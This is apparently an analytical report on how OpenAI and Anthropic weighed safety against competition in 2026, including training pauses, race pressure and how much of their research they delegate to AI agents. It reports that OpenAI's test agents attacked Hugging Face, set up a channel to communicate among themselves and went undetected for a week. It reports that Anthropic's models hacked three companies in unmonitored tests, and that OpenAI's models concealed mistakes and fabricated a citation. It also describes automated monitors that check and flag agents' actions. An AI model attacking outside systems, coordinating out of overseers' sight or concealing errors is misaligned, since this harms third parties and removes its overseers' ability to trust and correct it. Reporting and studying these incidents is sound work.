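OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to two separate developments, the company's own tests of Astra and an accident that had already harmed another company. In this case, OpenAI's leaders and its head of safety research agreed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained publicly that the models' abilities had advanced much faster and that OpenAI had committed itself to stepping in when they began to outpace its ability to keep them safe, as reported in EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities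 accelerate*. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. The stricter rules caused significant costs and delays to research, and Help Net Security added that the new monitoring raised by an estimated 20 per cent the computing power needed for the activity it covered. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the first step, on 7 August, one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security.

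OpenAI accepted these drawbacks with rivals close behind. PYMNTS headlined its article *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. A complete two-week stop would use up half of a one-month lead, but OpenAI stopped only part of its work and released Astra less than four weeks after the first restrictions. The episode shows that a frontier developer can halt important training in the middle of a race. It is weaker evidence about whether one would give up a lead, or hold back a finished model for months because safety staff had doubts about its goals.

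Speed also helped cause the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI had greatly accelerated its vetting of new models as competition grew, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. It often ran several tests at once, which produced more data than employees could keep up with. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were carrying out the attack (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports into its agents' attack on Hugging Face holds lessons*).

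Kahn also collects critics' questions, including why OpenAI did not end the test and pause training earlier, when it discovered that the agents had set up a way to communicate with one another. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but allowed them six days on site, limited them to the attack on Hugging Face and gave them no access to the model most responsible for it. About a tenth of the activity logs no longer existed. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore say whether an employee asked for a halt before the attack and was overruled.

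Kahn reports that Anthropic also temporarily paused some AI training at about this time. If so, OpenAI's pause did not lead its closest competitor to rush ahead in every area, though a short pause at each company is much less than an agreement between them.

### Decisions that involved the government

A company can also lose business by refusing a customer's request. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement allows broad military use.

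Anthropic kept to its limits and a competitor took the work, which is the pattern Kaplan had in mind when he said that stopping alone would help nobody. But the refusal also benefited Anthropic commercially, because Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. Leaders who assume that caution always loses customers may be overestimating how much business they would lose.

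The government can also impose a stop, even under an administration whose Treasury Secretary rejects a pause. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned almost three weeks later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Neither Anthropic's leaders nor its safety staff made that choice, so it is weak evidence of how they weigh safety against speed.

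### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Three days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He proposed that the leading companies be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they needed one to gain confidence in their safeguards, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site that draws on Reuters. Aidan Clark, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

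On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, said he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to the race between the two companies. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in support. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

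Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but differ over what an individual should do. Hubinger's position resembles the result in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where a firm that expects a catastrophe keeps racing because leaving would not prevent it. Anthropic's policy rules out non-disparagement terms that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns publicly, which may be one reason outsiders could follow this exchange.

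In *AI 2027*, alarmed safety staff face executives who call the evidence inconclusive. The split in September 2026 was different because Pachocki sits near the top of OpenAI and the chief executives voiced some of the same worries. Amodei called for slower progress that month. In August, Altman had asked for common safety standards across the industry and said that confidence in a model's safety would increasingly determine how fast development goes. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a watchdog for the most advanced models. In an essay quoted by the Hindustan Times, he described the companies as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". Amodei went furthest of the three, since standards and a watchdog would not necessarily slow development.

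Some employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down. Reporter.gr names two obstacles. The first is the deep distrust between Altman and Amodei, which matters because neither could easily check whether the other was keeping his word. The second is money, because each new ability helps to justify the next round of investment. Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and OpenAI needed funds to pay for the computing power behind its next models.

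The need for money creates a kind of race pressure that doesn't show up in measurements of capability. The leaders of a company with a comfortable technical lead could still feel unable to pause if investors expected a better model before buying shares. These leaders would be competing for capital, so a safety agreement with China would do little to relieve that pressure.

### Whether the warnings are publicity

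John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Hindustan Times in July that the Hugging Face story was "primarily a public-relations story". He sees it as part of a campaign that OpenAI began in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. In his view, the company openly calls its technology dangerous to suggest that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments and special treatment from regulators. The newspaper adds that the largest companies could afford expensive compulsory tests more easily than smaller ones.

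Companies' responses to regulation give this view some support. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that wanted someone else to slow the race might have welcomed those proposals. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, blames the developers for the race. He told Axios it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

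A desire for publicity explains a dramatic announcement shortly before a product launch much better than it explains a suspended training run, Coxon giving up his job, or an outside investigation that exposed how long OpenAI had failed to notice the attack. Thickstun spoke before the August pause and the outside report, so he didn't have to account for either. A company can also both believe its warnings and profit from them, as OpenAI probably did when it described Astra's cyberattack abilities and then sold access to the model.

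### How experts rate the danger of competition

The public disputes come from a few people with strong views. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a broader sample of 272 experts, who rated 24 dangers from AI over the five years to late 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in late 2025, before the 2026 cases described here.

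If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts expected "competitive dynamics" to be among the most harmful of the 24. They gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as for AI with dangerous capabilities. They put the chance of a catastrophe from it at 16.6 per cent, with a margin from 12.0 to 21.6, compared with 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

In this study, a catastrophe can mean more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, so 16.6 per cent is not the experts' estimate of a disaster on the scale Hubinger fears. Saeri and colleagues also define the category as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts therefore judged how much harm such a race would do and were not asked whether a close rival makes leaders overrule their safety staff. The category did not cover leaders who rely on AI advice.

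Assuming that companies and governments took practical precautions, the experts still gave competitive dynamics a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with more than 10 per cent for five of the 24 dangers. They assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the dangers to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

### What part AI played in these decisions

None of the companies has said that an AI advised it to loosen a rule, or to stop. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that humans still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. Its data showed that researchers rarely used coding agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The data cover research work, so they would not show whether an executive had privately asked a chatbot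 how to answer the board.

OpenAI's new safeguards use AI to promote caution. Automated systems monitor the models at work and raise alerts that can require staff to halt an activity. Staff make the decisions, but they rely on the software to alert them when one is needed.

Developers could become more dependent on AI if it comes to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. In that case, Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence, because the AI might have manipulated the facts. The AI could also influence a decision about a pause without offering strategic advice, because leaders and safety staff would be arguing over test results it had produced.

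## How much frontier developers already leave to their AI

AI already does much of the work that leads up to decisions at these companies. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research they hand to AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each step. Anthropic also let an outside group examine some of its internal data. These figures all concern research and engineering. Evidence about whether leaders consult AI on releases, pauses or rivals is much harder to find.

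### What "leads" means at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, the company's model, "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

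More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work was at AL3 or AL4. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was at AL5, where AI would identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it alone.

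Scripps News describes the supervisor's role at AL4 as mainly reviewing and approving work. This is delegation if the supervisor can tell good work from bad, and closer to deference if not. The 26 per cent may include both. Anthropic had its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records, so the measurement also relied on AI.

In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software does most of the monitoring. One system checks every action before the agent can carry it out, and that month it blocked over 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. Such a small number could mean that the agents seldom do anything alarming, or that the software misses much of what they do.

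In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and 12 per cent of the power used for research that AI carried out itself. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, these figures are conservative, because when work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work.

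### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

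OpenAI's 46 per cent and Anthropic's 26 per cent measure different things. An agent that succeeded at every task would score 100 per cent on OpenAI's measure even if researchers gave it very little to do. OpenAI also warned that changes in what researchers choose to delegate may explain part of the rise (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

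Success varied greatly by type of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's report with two reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian news site iXBT.

| Type of work | Tasks completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
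| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Agents' running time has grown even faster than their success rate, from 0.5 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in May to 5.7 by October. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described a similar September figure as days of research output, but running time is not the same as output. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

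### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

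METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. According to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI helped mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. They probably overestimated. Research also needs computing power, so progress should rise less than productivity, but a gap between 12-fold productivity and twofold progress is very large. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. METR also explained that counts of AI-written code can mislead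 because AI may use more lines to do the same job, or write low-value code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Whether or not competition causes Anthropic to rely on AI, it limits what the public can learn about that reliance.

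In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

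If METR's estimate is right, a developer that spends a week deliberating gives up about twice as much potential progress as it would have before the speed-up. Leaders in a hurry therefore have a somewhat better argument for deliberating less, though the pace is still far slower than in *AI 2027*.

### Safeguards missing inside the companies

Developers' ability to check their agents depends on safeguards they do not always use. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows at GovAI, raised this problem at a briefing in Washington in late September. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan said models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name any.

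Both companies have confirmed cases of running models without some of their safeguards. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Anthropic's statement that software checks every action may still be accurate, because it describes one internal platform in August, after the company had disclosed those break-ins.

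Testers have a legitimate reason to remove some restrictions, because they learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. This is not a reason to remove monitoring, which can record an attack without preventing it.

Chan also described the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records as "super, super unreliable". Investigators need such tools because people cannot read records on this scale unaided. In September OpenAI disclosed six other incidents, including cases where its models concealed mistakes and fabricated a citation. Either fault would be serious in a model that prepared evidence for a decision about a pause.

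### Whether leaders ask AI what to do

There is very little public evidence that the heads of these companies use AI to decide whether to release a model, pause, lobby a government or respond to a rival. Anthropic's published measures cover research, computing power and the oversight of agents, and OpenAI's cover research. METR interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's key staff, but it was studying the speed of research, and the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics.

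Some departments outside research now use AI heavily. OpenAI reports that its legal, finance and recruiting staff began producing most of their AI output with Codex, its agent for coding and other work, around April 2026. The average lawyer or recruiter there now uses Codex for more than 85 per cent of their AI-generated text. Lawyers can influence what a company releases and what it tells regulators, so some of this text may reach the company's leaders.

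But the measure counts text, and an agent working for an hour produces far more than a chatbot answering a question. The same caution applies to the 99.8 per cent that Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports for OpenAI's employees as a whole. A lawyer could use an agent to search a thousand contracts and still make every legal judgement personally.

Researchers' accounts of where ideas come from are more informative about judgement. Those who worked on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every main idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

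AI has also become better at choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. OpenAI's researchers still thought they were better at recognising promising ideas, but one had no confidence that this advantage would last.

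These are strategic choices of a kind, but researchers can soon see whether an experiment has worked, which isn't true of a pause. Still, if AI does well at research, that could persuade leaders to ask it whether to pause.

Public evidence about whether leaders use AI in these decisions is too limited to rule it out. Many executives at other companies say they rely on AI, and it would be surprising if those who build it never consulted it about strategy. But consulting AI is different from letting it decide, so the claim that AI provides the grounds for overruling safety staff remains unproven for these companies.

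### Why they rely on it

The companies mostly say they rely on AI because it is useful. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems because this speeds up the work. OpenAI hopes automated research will produce more capable and affordable AI, along with tools for safety and security, according to Help Net Security.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In one internal survey, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. In another, of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, the median respondent would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power. Nobody had to make either trade, so the answers may be exaggerated,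 but computing power is scarce and researchers would not lightly offer that much of it.

Saving money is a less convincing explanation. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it could sell some of that computing power to customers.

Anthropic's staff were already in the habit of relying on Claude before the latest models arrived. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in August 2025. Staff could fully delegate at most a fifth of their tasks, but Shibu (2025) reports in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* that they often took questions to Claude instead of colleagues. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to write and criticise code. A company whose staff lose those skills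 becomes less able to check its AI, even without pressure from rivals.

Competition probably increases this reliance. A faster research assistant is more valuable to a company whose rival is a month behind, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes companies working towards AI that improves itself even as they warn of its dangers. But OpenAI's recruiters and lawyers also took up agents quickly, and they are not racing to train a better model. Usefulness alone could explain most of the reliance these companies have disclosed, while competition could affect how fast they move and how much they hide.

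### Whether organisations change slowly

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and on open-ended ones.

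Frontier developers are a hard test for this argument because they adopt AI faster than almost anyone. The share of Anthropic's research work led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter in six months. At OpenAI, median use of Codex rose 56-fold among researchers and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. An organisation can evidently reorganise its daily work within months when its staff understand the tools and its leaders want them used.

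These companies are also unusual because they build the tools, employ people who can fix them, and can try a new model months before anyone else. A hospital or a ministry has none of these advantages, so the argument could fail inside Anthropic and still hold for most of the economy.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents do far worse at tasks whose results are hard to check. In support, METR's estimate of doubled progress applies to well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's researchers still find the agents weak at research judgement and at planning experiments. But some of the lowest success rates at OpenAI are for software engineering, where people can test the result by running the code, so the difficulty of checking results cannot be the only thing that holds agents back.

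Organisations seem to have changed how they supervise AI more slowly than how they use it. OpenAI had agents capable of breaking into another company before it had monitoring that would detect it. This lag makes AI more dangerous because people keep delegating work while their ability to check it falls behind.

If AI remains much weaker on open-ended questions, it will for some time be a poor adviser on whether to pause. Automation bias could still lead executives to rely on it before it is a good adviser. A chief executive could ask Claude or Codex about a pause without new software or a reorganisation.
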